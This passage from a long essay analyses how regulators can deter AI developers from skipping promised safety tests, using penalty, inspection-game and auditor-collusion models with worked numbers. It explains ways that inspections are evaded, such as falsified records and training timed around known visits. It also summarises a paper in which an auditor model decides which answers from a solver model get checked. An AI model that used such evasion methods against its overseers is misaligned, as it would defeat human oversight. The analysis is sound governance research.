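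Polinsky and Shavell add a practical reason for graduated penalties. One inspection can reveal several kinds of breach, and the most serious kind determines how often inspectors must visit. If a quarter of releases are already inspected because of the test, a $5 million penalty is enough to deter a late incident report that saves the developer $1 million. Raising the penalty to $500 million would not reduce the number of inspections, because the more serious breach still requires them.

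### Wrongful findings and risk

Inspectors make mistakes in both directions. In Polinsky and Shavell's version of the deterrence condition, the expected penalty becomes

(1 − A − C) × p × F,

where A is the chance that a guilty party escapes after detection and C is the chance that an innocent one pays. Both kinds of mistake therefore weaken deterrence.

At the 5% rate of wrongful findings assumed earlier, an honest developer's expected loss is nearly $7 million per release under any combination of q and F that just deters a breach. A larger penalty makes the loss rarer but bigger. An honest developer has a one in 75 chance of wrongly paying a $500 million penalty, or a one in 1,500 chance of wrongly paying a $10 billion one. Anyone who prefers the smaller penalty must therefore believe that one wrongful penalty of $10 billion does more harm than 20 of $500 million.

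Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, build that belief into a model of a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants who may fake their information. The firm checks applicants with probability p. The severity Δ is the gap between an applicant's payoff when accepted and when caught, and the law or the applicant's means limit it. Faking stops when

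p × Δ ≥ D,

where D is how much more faking pays than the best honest choice. A check wrongly flags an honest applicant some fraction α as often as it catches a faker. If the firm does not bear the harm of false accusations, the value of its scheme is

1 − (sα + k) × D/Δ,

where s is the share of qualified applicants and k is the cost of checking. This always rises with Δ, so the firm picks the harshest penalty available and checks as little as possible. A planner who also counts a harm of κΔ²/2 for each wrongly flagged applicant, where κ sets the scale of the harm, prefers a severity of

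Δ* = √(2(sα + k)/(κsα)).

D does not appear in this formula. When faking becomes more profitable, the planner should check more often and leave the penalty alone.

A simplified version for the running example assumes that a wrongful $500 million penalty does $50 million of real damage, through lost jobs and abandoned research, and that the damage grows with the square of the penalty. The cheapest combination is then a penalty of about $447 million and an inspection probability of 0.30, at a total cost of $1.2 million per release. With a $5 billion penalty, the total would be $6.7 million, nearly all of it damage from wrongful penalties.

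This conclusion depends on the assumption that damage grows with the square of the penalty. If damage grew only in proportion to the penalty, the planner would agree with the firm. The conclusion also does not hold when the developer's gain is large. If a developer stood to gain $1 billion, deterring it with a $447 million penalty would require more inspections than there are releases, so the penalty would have to rise to at least $1.3 billion.

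Risk aversion strengthens the case for moderate fines, but only if some developers break the rule or inspectors make mistakes. A risk-averse offender suffers more from a small chance of a huge fine than from a certain fine of the same average size, and Polinsky and Shavell count that suffering as a loss to society. But developers can keep a promise to test for 60 days. If they all do and inspectors never err, nobody bears any risk and the largest fine is again the best. If inspectors do err, the case for moderation returns because the honest majority bears the risk. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who fear a wrongful finding also take excessive precautions, which here could mean testing for 75 days when 60 would do.

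Developers may not dislike risk. According to Becker, people with experience of the courts commonly believe that the chance of conviction affects crime more than the size of the punishment does. In Becker's model, this belief implies that offenders like risk. A developer that likes risk would prefer a one in 125 chance of losing $12.5 billion to a one in five chance of losing $500 million, and rare inspections would fail to deter it.

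### What courts will enforce

Becker acknowledged that judges or juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, so a larger penalty can deter less than a smaller one. Suppose courts would uphold a $500 million penalty 90% of the time and a $1.25 billion penalty 30% of the time. The average penalty after a detected breach would be $450 million with the smaller penalty and $375 million with the larger, so the inspector would have to examine 28% of releases in the first case and 33% in the second. The 90% and 30% rates are invented, but a larger penalty deters less whenever the chance that courts uphold it falls by a greater factor than the penalty rises.

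The limit may itself depend on what people expect. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models companies that promise customers effective human oversight of AI systems. Customers cannot see whether a company really keeps staff who are able to overrule the system, so the company pledges to pay if its service fails. The pledge is convincing only if

θ × M ≥ 1,

where θ is the chance that the customer can prove the failure and M is the payment as a multiple of the customer's loss. M is the smaller of two numbers: the multiple that the company can afford and the multiple that courts will enforce.

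Under English law, courts strike down a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes that a court will see such an interest in human oversight only where pledges are large enough to be convincing, which depends in turn on what people expect courts to enforce. If m is the multiple that people expect, the next one is

1 + λ × (the share of cases in which a pledge of m would be convincing),

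where λ is the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest. With λ = 3, Bauer's figure for England, expectations above 1.77 climb to 4 and those below it sink to 1, which is bare compensation. A temporary shock can therefore do lasting damage. If insurers withdraw and companies can afford only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, the enforceable multiple ends up at 1 and stays there after insurance returns. A withdrawal of one period has no lasting effect.

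Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose these values to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data. Bauer also knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The model concerns contracts, so it applies more to commitments in private agreements than to regulators' fines. The condition θ × M ≥ 1 is better supported, because it is the deterrence condition with the penalty written as a multiple. If courts applied the same multiples to a developer's gain, a limit of 4 would require inspections of 31% of releases, and a limit of 1.77 would require 71%. With a limit of 1, imperfect inspections could not deter a breach even if they covered every release.

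### Hiding the breach

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number. Malik argued in 1990, in work that Polinsky and Shavell cite, that high sanctions can lead offenders to put more effort into avoiding detection. Suppose that for $20 million a developer can alter its records so well that the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the inspector examines a quarter of releases, hiding reduces the expected penalty by a tenth of F, so it pays once F exceeds $200 million. At $500 million, a developer that breaks its promise and hides the evidence makes

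$100 million − $50 million − $20 million = $30 million.

The penalty that was just large enough no longer deters. The inspector can restore deterrence by raising the penalty to $800 million or by examining 40% of releases, which costs an extra $0.3 million per release.

In this example, Becker's exchange of fewer inspections for a larger penalty leaves the saving from hiding at $50 million, because q × F stays at $125 million. But it increases the reward for intimidating employees, because tips do not become rarer when the inspector cuts back. Suppose an insider reveals 10% of breaches. With a penalty of $1.25 billion, tips alone create an expected loss of $125 million, so the inspector could stop inspecting. A developer that silenced its staff would then run no risk and keep the whole $100 million. With a $500 million penalty and inspections of 14% of releases, silencing the staff would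 leave it with about $44 million.

Developers also influence how easy they are to inspect long before any breach. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how open to make its system to auditors and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Customers refuse to buy below a minimum level of openness, and the vendor provides only this minimum because more openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. If switching to another vendor is expensive, the customer has little use for evidence of harm and monitors less, which lowers the vendor's risk further. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance: the paperwork is in order, but the vendor does too little about the harm.

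In their numerical example, which they call illustrative, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. With costly switching and no independent audits, it falls only to 0.37. Cheaper switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero.

In this model, a larger penalty lowers the chance of harm. Its equations imply that doubling the penalty when switching is costly and there are no audits would lower that chance from 0.37 to about 0.19. This is partly because customers set the minimum level of openness, so the vendor cannot respond by becoming more opaque. Where developers can negotiate the minimum, a larger penalty gives them more reason to bargain it down. A regulator should therefore secure access to logs and staff before raising penalties.

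### Heavier scrutiny after a breach

When the law or a developer's ability to pay limits the penalty, the inspector can add to it by treating the developer differently in future. Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) proposed this as an explanation for why many firms obey environmental rules despite low expected fines. In its model, firms move between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines, depending on what earlier inspections found. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) later tested the model in a laboratory.

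Suppose the law caps the fine at $100 million. Even if the inspector examines every release, the expected fine is $80 million, so every developer skips every test. Now suppose the inspector keeps two lists:

- On the standard list, it examines a quarter of releases, and a developer caught in a breach moves to the watch list.
- On the watch list, it examines every release, and each clean inspection gives the developer a 15% chance of returning to the standard list.

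Suppose also that a developer values each release 10% less than the one before it.

A breach earns $80 million on average on the standard list and $20 million on the watch list. A developer on the standard list that skips its test has an 80% chance of still being there for its next release. A compliant developer on the watch list has a 15% chance of being on the standard list by then. The advantage of being on the standard list is therefore

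advantage = 80 + 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.15) × advantage,

which gives about $193 million. Compliance on the watch list raises the chance of return from 3% (when an inspection misses a breach) to 15%. That is worth 0.12 × 0.9 × $193 million, or about $20.8 million, slightly more than the $20 million from another breach. The developer therefore runs the test for as long as it is on the watch list. Over time it spends 57% of its releases there, so it keeps its promise 57% of the time under a fine that could not otherwise deter it at all. Inspections cost $1.36 million per release on average.

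But developers on the watch list obey only because they expect to break the rule later, on the standard list. A regulator might accept this for minor pollution, but probably not for tests of dangerous models.

Deterring breaches on both lists requires a watch list that is costly even for a compliant developer. Suppose that each release by a developer on the watch list must wait 30 days for an outside review, that each wait costs the developer $50 million, and that a clean inspection gives the developer a 25% chance of returning to the standard list. The expected cost of these delays adds about $138 million to the $100 million fine. Inspecting 53% of releases by developers on the standard list is then enough to deter every breach, and the watch list stays empty.

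These results require a developer that cares about future releases and an inspector that knows what compliance costs. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration*, Raymond (1999) argues that Harrington's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and their compliance costs are known, and may fail without it. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, compliance responded less sharply than the model predicts.

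Concentrating penalties on repeat offenders can also weaken deterrence. Shimshack and Ward (2018) studied enforcement of the US Clean Water Act and found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. Threatening firms that rarely break the rules takes few enforcement resources because the regulator seldom has to carry out the threat. This is a reason to keep a serious penalty for an AI developer's first breach and use the watch list in addition to it.

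### Confessions, deposits and delays

A developer may discover its own breach, for example when a manager learns that a team stopped a test after 40 days. Kaplow and Shavell worked out in 1994 how a lower penalty can persuade offenders to come forward without weakening deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's illustration, an offender faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, or $100 on average, but pays only $99 if it confesses. The offender confesses, and the offence is almost as unattractive as before. In the running example, the corresponding charge is just under $100 million. A charge of $50 million would be too low, because a developer could skip the test, confess and still keep $50 million.

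Confessions let the authority act before a breach does harm, in this case by ordering the missing 20 days of testing. They also free inspectors for other releases. If an inspector can examine 5 of 20 releases and four developers confess, the chance of inspection for each of the other 16 rises from 25% to 31%. With a penalty capped at $300 million, the expected penalty then rises from $60 million to $75 million. That is still less than the $100 million needed, so confessions only partly make up for the cap.

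Deposits deal with developers that cannot pay a penalty. The developer hands over the money before release and gets it back if no breach is found within a set period. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that similar requirements can improve decisions about risk but may keep out parties whose activities are worthwhile but who have few assets. More frequent inspections reduce this problem because they allow a smaller deposit. A developer could choose between a $500 million deposit with a quarter of its releases inspected and a $125 million deposit with all of them inspected. If tying up money costs 5% a year and the developer makes one release a year, the smaller deposit saves it nearly $19 million and costs the inspector $1.5 million more. This reverses Becker's advice to combine large penalties with infrequent inspections, because large penalties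 are costly when the developer has to set the money aside.

Insurance could replace the deposit. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they cannot. An insurer would have as much trouble as anyone else telling whether a developer ran its tests. Cover may also be hard to buy. Bauer reports that exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026.

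Other penalties take away time or access. In the running example, the developer gains time from the breach, so the inspector can set a delay that deters it without knowing what that time is worth. If skipping 60 days of testing has a one in five chance of discovery, delaying the developer's next release by 60/0.2 = 300 days deters it, whether a day is worth $1.7 million or $17 million. If every release is inspected, a delay of 75 days is enough.

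The calculation assumes that all days are worth the same. A day's head start over a rival may be worth far more than a day of later delay costs, and 300 days may be longer than a model's commercial life. Unlike a fine, delay also deprives customers of a product. For similar reasons, Polinsky and Shavell reserve prison, their main example of a penalty other than a fine, for cases where the largest possible fine is not enough. They also see a role for personal penalties when a company cannot control its employees by threatening their pay or jobs. That might apply to a manager who collects a bonus for an early launch and leaves before anyone finds the breach.

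### When the harm could be catastrophic

The penalty needed to deter a developer depends only on its gain, but how much a society should spend on deterrence depends on the harm. Polinsky and Shavell connect the two by setting the fine at h/p, where h is the expected harm from the offence, so that people offend only when they gain more than others lose. If skipping the test adds a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion, and with p at 0.2 the fine is $5 billion. That is ten times the fine needed to deter a developer that gains $100 million. It deters every developer that gains less than $1 billion, which leaves room for error in estimating the gain.

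Few developers could pay $5 billion, so the inspection probability has to do more of the work. Suppose that the penalty cap is $500 million and that the inspector knows only that the gain lies somewhere between zero and $400 million, with every value equally likely. Since 0.8 × $500 million is $400 million, inspecting a given share of releases deters the same share of breaches. One more percentage point of inspection costs $20,000 per release and is worth paying for as long as

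h − 400q > 2, in millions of dollars.

If the expected harm is $102 million, the inspector should inspect only a quarter of releases. If it is $402 million or more, the inspector should inspect every release. At $1 billion, even raising the inspection rate from 99% to 100% prevents a net loss of about $6 million and costs $20,000.

This calculation follows Becker in subtracting the developer's gain from the harm. Stigler doubted that society places any value on what offenders gain from crimes such as murder or arson. If the gain does not count, inspecting every release is worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds $2 million. On either view, the case for inspecting every release is strong when a disaster is a serious possibility, even without a precise estimate of the odds.

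The possibility of catastrophic harm is also a reason to punish the skipped test itself. A law could instead make developers pay only for disasters they cause. Burnat and Davidson favour this kind of liability as one remedy, because a vendor cannot avoid it by being hard to audit. But if skipping the test adds only a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, a developer must stand to lose $100 billion before the threat outweighs a $100 million gain. A $500 million penalty is enough if the law punishes the skipped test, and the inspector can find the breach before anyone is hurt.

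Some developers may still gain more from a breach than they could pay in penalties, so the inspector also needs the power to prevent breaches. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation and mention businesses that lose the right to operate in certain fields. The equivalent for AI developers is a rule that no model goes on sale until an inspector has confirmed the 60 days of testing. The rule works however much the developer stands to gain, but if inspectors detect breaches at a rate of 0.8, one in five untested models would still go on sale.

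## Theory: inspectors who cannot bind themselves

An inspector that deters every breach has a reason to stop inspecting, and developers that notice can go back to skipping tests. Assuming that the inspector is bound to an inspection rule removes this problem, but an agency whose budget and leadership change every few years may be unable to convince developers that it will keep to such a rule.

### The inspection game

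Suppose the developer and the inspector each choose without seeing the other's choice. The inspector gains B from catching a breach, where B includes the harm averted and any credit or money the inspector receives. In the running example, let B be $50 million and the penalty $500 million. The table gives the average result of each combination of choices, in millions of dollars. It leaves out the harm from the breach itself, which the inspector's choice affects only through B.

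| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the test | Developer −300, inspector +38 | Developer +100, inspector 0 |
| Developer runs the test | Developer 0, inspector −2 | Developer 0, inspector 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing its choice. If the developer runs the test, the inspector saves $2 million by staying away. If the inspector stays away, the developer gains $100 million by skipping the test. When the developer skips the test, an inspection is worth $38 million on average, but if the inspector inspects, the developer does better by running the test.

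The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both sides are unpredictable. The developer must be indifferent between its two choices, which requires G − q × d × F = 0. The inspector must be indifferent too. If x is the share of releases with a breach, an inspection brings in x × d × B on average and costs c, so

q = G/(d × F) and x = c/(d × B).

In the example, q is 100/400 = 25% and x is 2/40 = 5%. The inspection probability is the same as under a binding rule, but one release in 20 now goes out without the full test. Some breaches must occur, because otherwise the inspector would have no reason to visit. In 100 releases, the inspector makes 25 visits for $50 million. On average it catches 1.25 of the five breaches, which is worth $50 million to it, and misses the other 3.75.

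Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, which leads to some odd results.

| Change to the example | Inspection probability | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| Penalty doubles to $1 billion | 12.5% | 5% |
| Gain from breach doubles to $200 million | 50% | 5% |
| Inspection cost halves to $1 million | 25% | 2.5% |
| Detection rate halves to 0.4 | 50% | 10% |
| Inspector's value from a catch falls to $5 million | 25% | 50% |
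| Inspector's value from a catch rises to $1 billion | 25% | 0.25% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections but does not change the breach rate. Undetected breaches rise slightly, from 4 to 4.5 per 100 releases. Cheaper inspections, better detection and an inspector with more at stake all reduce breaches. An inspector that cares about the full harm of a disaster behaves almost as if it were bound by a rule. One that gets little credit for catching a breach tolerates a great many of them.

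*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* applies the same game to two AI models in training. A "solver" produces answers and an "auditor" decides which ones to send for an expensive check. The rewards are training signals, so an incentive here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely. The model adds a cost to the auditor for flagging a good answer. In the running example, if 5% of inspections of honest developers wrongly find a breach and each wrongful finding costs the inspector $50 million in appeals and reputation, the breach rate becomes

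(2 + 2.5)/(40 + 2.5) = 10.6%.

Fear of accusing the innocent makes the inspector more reluctant, and the developer takes advantage of it.

### Whether larger penalties reduce breaches

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this reasoning to criminals and the police. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating an opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", according to Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. A driver who considers only the chance of being caught makes this mistake, because that chance depends on how many drivers speed. Spengler contrasts this argument with Becker's, explaining that on Tsebelis's account, combining the largest penalty with very little detection works only if the chance of detection does not depend on what offenders do.

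A larger penalty still has no effect on the breach rate when developers do not decide at random whether to test a model. Suppose developers' gains from a breach are spread evenly between zero and $400 million, and each developer knows only its own gain. The inspector then examines a random 95% of releases, and the 5% of developers with gains above $380 million skip the test. With a $1 billion penalty, the inspector examines 47.5% of releases, and the same 5% of developers skip the test.

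But the result has limits. If the penalty is below $125 million, every developer breaks its promise, even if the inspector checks every release. Raising the penalty past that threshold cuts the breach rate from 100% to 5%. A shortage of inspectors raises the threshold. If the inspector has staff for only 10% of releases, the penalty must reach $1.25 billion before it has any effect. Since few people can inspect AI developers, penalties may well matter more in practice than in Tsebelis's game.

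Penalties also matter if the inspector benefits from them. If an agency keeps a tenth of each fine and has no other reason to value a catch, raising the penalty from $500 million to $1 billion raises B from $50 million to $100 million and lowers the breach rate from 5% to 2.5%.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes fine revenue in a model of "machine unlearning", the removal of a person's data from a trained AI model. The operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, but more thorough removal makes the AI model less accurate. The auditor chooses how many tests to run and values both fines and thorough removal. In the model, larger fines improve compliance, but with diminishing returns. Most of the improvement in the simulations came before the fine exceeded about twice the cost of a single test. The auditor may also run fewer tests as deletion requests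 increase, because operators then remove data less thoroughly and are easier to catch.

Other critics have changed the game's payoffs or how players reach them. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that more severe punishment may affect offending after all. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, challenged the other half of the prediction, that a larger reward for the inspector reduces breaches. Conclusions about who responds to which incentive evidently depend on how the game is set up.

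Ishikawa and Fontanari drop the assumption that both sides calculate the equilibrium. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better. With very large populations, the crime and inspection rates circle around the equilibrium forever, because inspectors stop inspecting when crime is rare, crime then rises, inspectors return, and crime falls again. With smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour. Crime is likely to disappear when penalties are either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and it is most likely to take over when penalties are in between.

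When inspectors are extremely scarce, however, the penalty again has no effect. The outcome depends on whether the crime rate starts above or below the level at which inspections break even, which is 5% in the running example. If it starts below, inspectors stop inspecting and everyone turns to crime. This could plausibly happen to a new AI inspectorate that opens when breaches are rare. The favourable result for high penalties is harder to apply to AI developers. In the model, people only copy others, so a behaviour can never return once nobody practises it, but a developer can think of skipping a test without having seen a rival do it.

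The two AI models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also adjust gradually, and they generally would not settle into their equilibrium. The paper's remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training to hold the pair near good behaviour with few audits. A regulator could hardly rewrite its penalties that often. Experimenters have tested the paradox on people, who do not behave exactly like any of these models.

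### Announcing the rule first

The 5% of breaches occur because the inspector cannot commit in advance to how often it will inspect. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets the inspector announce its inspection probabilities beforehand. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, calls this arrangement leadership. The inspected party cannot lead in this way, because it has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten a breach.

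*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) gives a simple version of the result. The inspector announces the same probability it would have used anyway, 25%. The developer is then indifferent between keeping its promise and breaking it, but in equilibrium it keeps it. If it didn't, the inspector could announce a slightly higher probability, such as 26%, which would make keeping the promise strictly better for the developer. The developer is no worse off than it would be without the announcement, since it earns nothing extra on average in either game.

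The inspector's gain from announcing depends on how much harm a breach does. Suppose first that the harm is $50 million and that catching a breach prevents all of it. Without an announcement, the average loss is 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million per release, counting the cost of inspections and the harm they prevent. With an announcement, the only cost is 0.25 × $2 million = $0.5 million for inspections, so announcing saves $2 million per release.

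Now suppose that a breach would cause the public $1 billion in expected harm, but the inspector still acts as if catching one were worth only $50 million, roughly what it gains in budget and reputation. The breach rate is still 5%, so the public can expect about $50 million of harm per release, minus the small amount that inspections prevent. A binding rule is therefore most valuable where the inspector has much less at stake than the public.

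An announcement helps only if developers believe it. Once they comply, the inspector can save $0.5 million per release by secretly not inspecting. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel, or some other device that orders inspections with a probability anyone can verify. Counting inspections afterwards is unreliable when there are few releases. With 20 releases a year and a true rate of 25%, an honest inspector would make two or fewer visits in about one year in eleven, so a year with two visits proves little. A public draw after each release would avoid this problem.

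A limited inspection budget can also undo the effect of the announcement. In von Stengel's full model, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, and the inspected party can count them. It obeys the rules while any visits remain and breaks them freely after the last one. An AI inspector should therefore avoid a fixed annual quota if developers can tell when it has been used up.

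*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing inspection procedures in advance leads the inspected party to behave legally, even when inspections can raise false alarms.

Announcing an inspection rate first serves the inspector's goals, though, which may differ from the public's. Lin and colleagues compare auditors of data removal that disclose how many tests they will run with auditors that keep the number secret. A secret number cannot influence the operator, so the auditor runs however many tests bring in the most fine revenue after costs. Disclosure always raises the auditor's total payoff. But if the auditor values revenue enough relative to compliance, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and operators remove data less thoroughly. A law that lets an AI inspector announce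 its own inspection rate should therefore set a minimum.

A developer can publicly withdraw a voluntary AI commitment, unlike the duties Maschler had in mind. It might blame a rival's launch, and then there is no breach to inspect. The inspector's advantage from moving first is safer where the commitment is in law or a signed agreement.

### Reports that nobody is bound to check

The same weakness affects rules that use a developer's report as the trigger. In the earlier case, 30% of new models are dangerous and a "below" report avoids the 60-day test. An inspector that cannot bind itself investigates "below" reports only if at least 5% of them are false. The share of false reports reaches 5% only when developers report about 12% of dangerous models as harmless.

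The problem gets worse as dangerous models become rarer. If 5% of models are dangerous, the share of false reports reaches 5% only when developers report every dangerous model as harmless. If fewer are dangerous, the inspector never inspects and every dangerous model goes untested. An inspector bound by a rule would still examine a quarter of the reports, which would deter all false ones. The inspector could also avoid this problem by placing a much higher value on catching a dangerous model.

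Honest developers also make it easier for the others to cheat without prompting inspections. Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's 1986 model of the tax system divides taxpayers into those who always comply and those who comply only when it pays. In the AI example, if half of developers always keep their promises, the others can break theirs 10% of the time before the overall rate reaches 5%, the point at which inspecting becomes worthwhile. If 96% always keep them, the remaining 4% can skip every test and inspecting will still not be worthwhile. A public record of good behaviour by most of the industry is therefore a weak reason to stop inspecting. Similarly, in Fahad Khalil's 1997 work on contracts, a principal that cannot bind itself to audits will carry them out only if some cheating remains.

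Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, asks which part of a policy a regulator most needs to commit to in advance. In the model, a regulator sets a pollution standard for a firm. Only the firm knows how cleanly it can operate, but the regulator can find out by inspecting it. The regulator cannot impose fines, and the firm can always leave the market.

- A regulator that can fix both its standards and its inspection probabilities inspects some firms at random and rewards those that told the truth with a looser standard.
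- One that can fix only its standards can still make inspections believable. It sets a fallback standard so strict that the firm will leave unless an inspection takes place. Staying at home would then cost the regulator everything it hoped to get from the firm, so it inspects.
- One that can fix only its inspections does no better, and sometimes worse. It has to inspect some firms that it would rather have turned away.

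The fallback standard resembles a rule that a model cannot go on sale until an inspector has confirmed the test. Such a rule also binds the inspector, because a government that wants the product, the jobs and the tax revenue has to send someone. The disadvantage is that inspections can no longer be random, because each report either always leads to an inspection or never does. In the running example, inspecting every "below" report instead of a random quarter of them costs about $1 million more per release. For dangerous models, that seems worth paying to ensure that inspections happen.

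### Paying someone else to inspect

A government could also delegate inspections to an auditor whose pay gives it a reason to keep inspecting. Mookherjee and Nahum Melumad showed in 1989 that delegation can replace a binding rule. Ahmadzadeh notes that in their work the government cannot bind itself to inspections but can bind itself to payments after them. In the inspection game, an auditor that pays its own costs and earns only bounties needs $50 million per catch to keep inspecting when the breach rate is 5%. If the government refunds $1.9 million of the $2 million cost of each inspection, a bounty of $2.5 million is enough. If it refunds the full cost, the auditor is willing to inspect at whatever rate the contract requires, even when there are no breaches. However, the contract must be public and hard to change, or the government will cut the fees once everyone complies.

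A full refund gets inspectors to visit, but it may not make them inspect carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators that a government licenses to oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools, which cost it one unit of profit. The companies see this decision before they decide whether to develop AI safely.

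The market fails when regulators earn a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. If a regulator buys good tools, its companies behave safely to avoid being caught, so it finds nothing and loses one unit. A regulator with poor tools also finds nothing, but spends nothing. In the long run no regulator invests in good tools, and companies behave as they would without regulation. Bounties look better in the inspection game because the developer there cannot see whether an inspection is coming. In this market, the developer can see how good its regulator is and adapts.

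Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back if it misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator with good tools deters its companies and keeps 0.2 after costs, while one with poor tools misses unsafe companies and ends with nothing. Many regulators in the simulations then buy good tools, but some don't because they become complacent when companies are safe anyway. Very large payments lead regulators to slow down companies even where the risks are low, but in the model this is a serious drawback only if an AI disaster would do little harm to outsiders.

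The scheme depends on someone else finding the breaches that regulators miss, and the model assumes that the government always does. If the government finds only one in ten, a regulator with poor tools keeps its payment nine times out of ten, so the payment must be more than ten times the cost of good tools instead of just above that cost. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need strong monitoring of its own, which somewhat weakens the case for delegating. They also warn that bounties give regulators a reason to invent or exaggerate breaches, and that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty. If evaluators win future work by publishing alarming findings, an evaluator that deters developers from breaking the rules may look unproductive.

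### Auditors who take the developer's side

An auditor that finds a breach could take a bribe to hide it. A developer facing a $500 million penalty would pay almost that much for a clean report, in cash or, more discreetly, in future contracts. Jean Tirole analysed this kind of collusion in 1986, using a model with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. To prevent it, the owner must pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting the truth as the worker would pay to suppress it. If keeping a bribe secret wastes half its value, a reward of $250 million is enough in the AI example. The government could fund the reward from the penalty, but a reward that large would also strongly tempt auditors to accuse innocent developers. Larger penalties make both problems worse, because they increase the bribe a developer would pay and therefore the reward needed to prevent it.

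An alternative is to check the auditor's work. In 1993 Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied firms that combine an inside auditor, who may collude, with an outside auditor who is honest but expensive. Suppose a second auditor repeats 10% of inspections that reported no breach and finds a hidden one 80% of the time. A corrupt deal then has an 8% chance of exposure. To make the deal unprofitable, exposure must cost the developer and the first auditor a combined $5.75 billion on top of the original penalty. If the second auditor repeats half of these inspections, this extra amount falls to $750 million. Occasional rechecks are a weak defence against bribery when so much money is at stake. They may be more useful against laziness. A trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used them alongside other changes.

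When every developer complies, a careful auditor and one that never leaves the office submit identical reports. David Rahman proposed a way to tell them apart in 2012: the principal secretly arranges for some violations and rewards the monitor for finding them. In the running example, the government could plant a breach in 5% of inspections, for instance by asking a developer to remove 20 days from a copy of its test log. A careful auditor finds 80% of these, so a bonus of

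$2 million/(0.05 × 0.8) = $50 million

per planted breach just pays for careful work. That is the same sum as the inspector's value from a catch in the original game, and for the same reason. An inspector needs something to find in 5% of cases, and planted breaches can supply it, so the real ones no longer have to. If the government plants breaches in 20% of inspections, the bonus falls to $12.5 million. In both cases the average cost is $2 million per inspection, no more than the inspection itself.

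An auditor could collect the bonus without doing any work by reporting a breach every time, so at a 5% planting rate each false accusation must cost the auditor about $2.6 million. The auditor must also be unable to recognise a planted breach, which is hard to ensure if a small group of developers and auditors know each other well. The developer has to help with the deception and could warn the auditor as a favour. To plant a breach, the government should falsify records instead of letting anyone skip a real test on a dangerous model, which limits the method to breaches that would show up in records.

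## Theory: random, scheduled and permanent inspection

The calculations so far have assumed that an inspector who checks a release has an 80% chance of discovering a breach, whether the visit takes place during the promised test or months later. This is only true if the evidence lasts. If it doesn't, the timing of visits matters as well as their number.

Suppose a developer has promised to spend 60 days testing the finished version of a model, but instead keeps training it for those 60 days, releases it on schedule and announces that the test went well. An inspector who arrived during the 60 days would find the model still in training, but one who arrived later would find no evidence of the extra training if the developer kept no records.

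If inspectors visit once a year on a date the developer knows, the developer can easily fit the 60 days between two visits. The detection probability is then zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter the breach. Some polluters already exploit known monitoring schedules in this way.

### Visits at random times

Random visits leave no safe period. Suppose an inspector makes λ visits a year on average, and a visit is equally likely on any day, no matter when the last one took place. The chance of at least one visit during a 60-day breach is

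1 − exp(−λ × 60/365),

where the exponential term is the chance that no visit falls within the 60 days. Multiplying the result by the detection rate of 0.8 gives the detection probability, p. The table assumes that a second visit would miss whatever the first one missed.

| Visits per year | Records kept after the breach | Detection probability p | Penalty needed | Inspection cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
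| 1, on a known date | None | 0 | None is enough | $2 million |
| 1 on average, at random | None | 0.12 | $825 million | $2 million |
| 4 on average, at random | None | 0.39 | $259 million | $8 million |
| 1 on average, at random | 1 year | 0.55 | $182 million | $2 million |
| 1 on average, at random | 3 years | 0.77 | $131 million | $2 million |

An inspector could instead pick one secret day in each calendar year. This would catch slightly more breaches if developers ignored past visits. But a developer visited in March would know it was safe until the end of December. Von Stengel's inspector with a fixed number of visits has the same problem. A constant rate avoids it because developers can learn nothing about the next visit from past ones.

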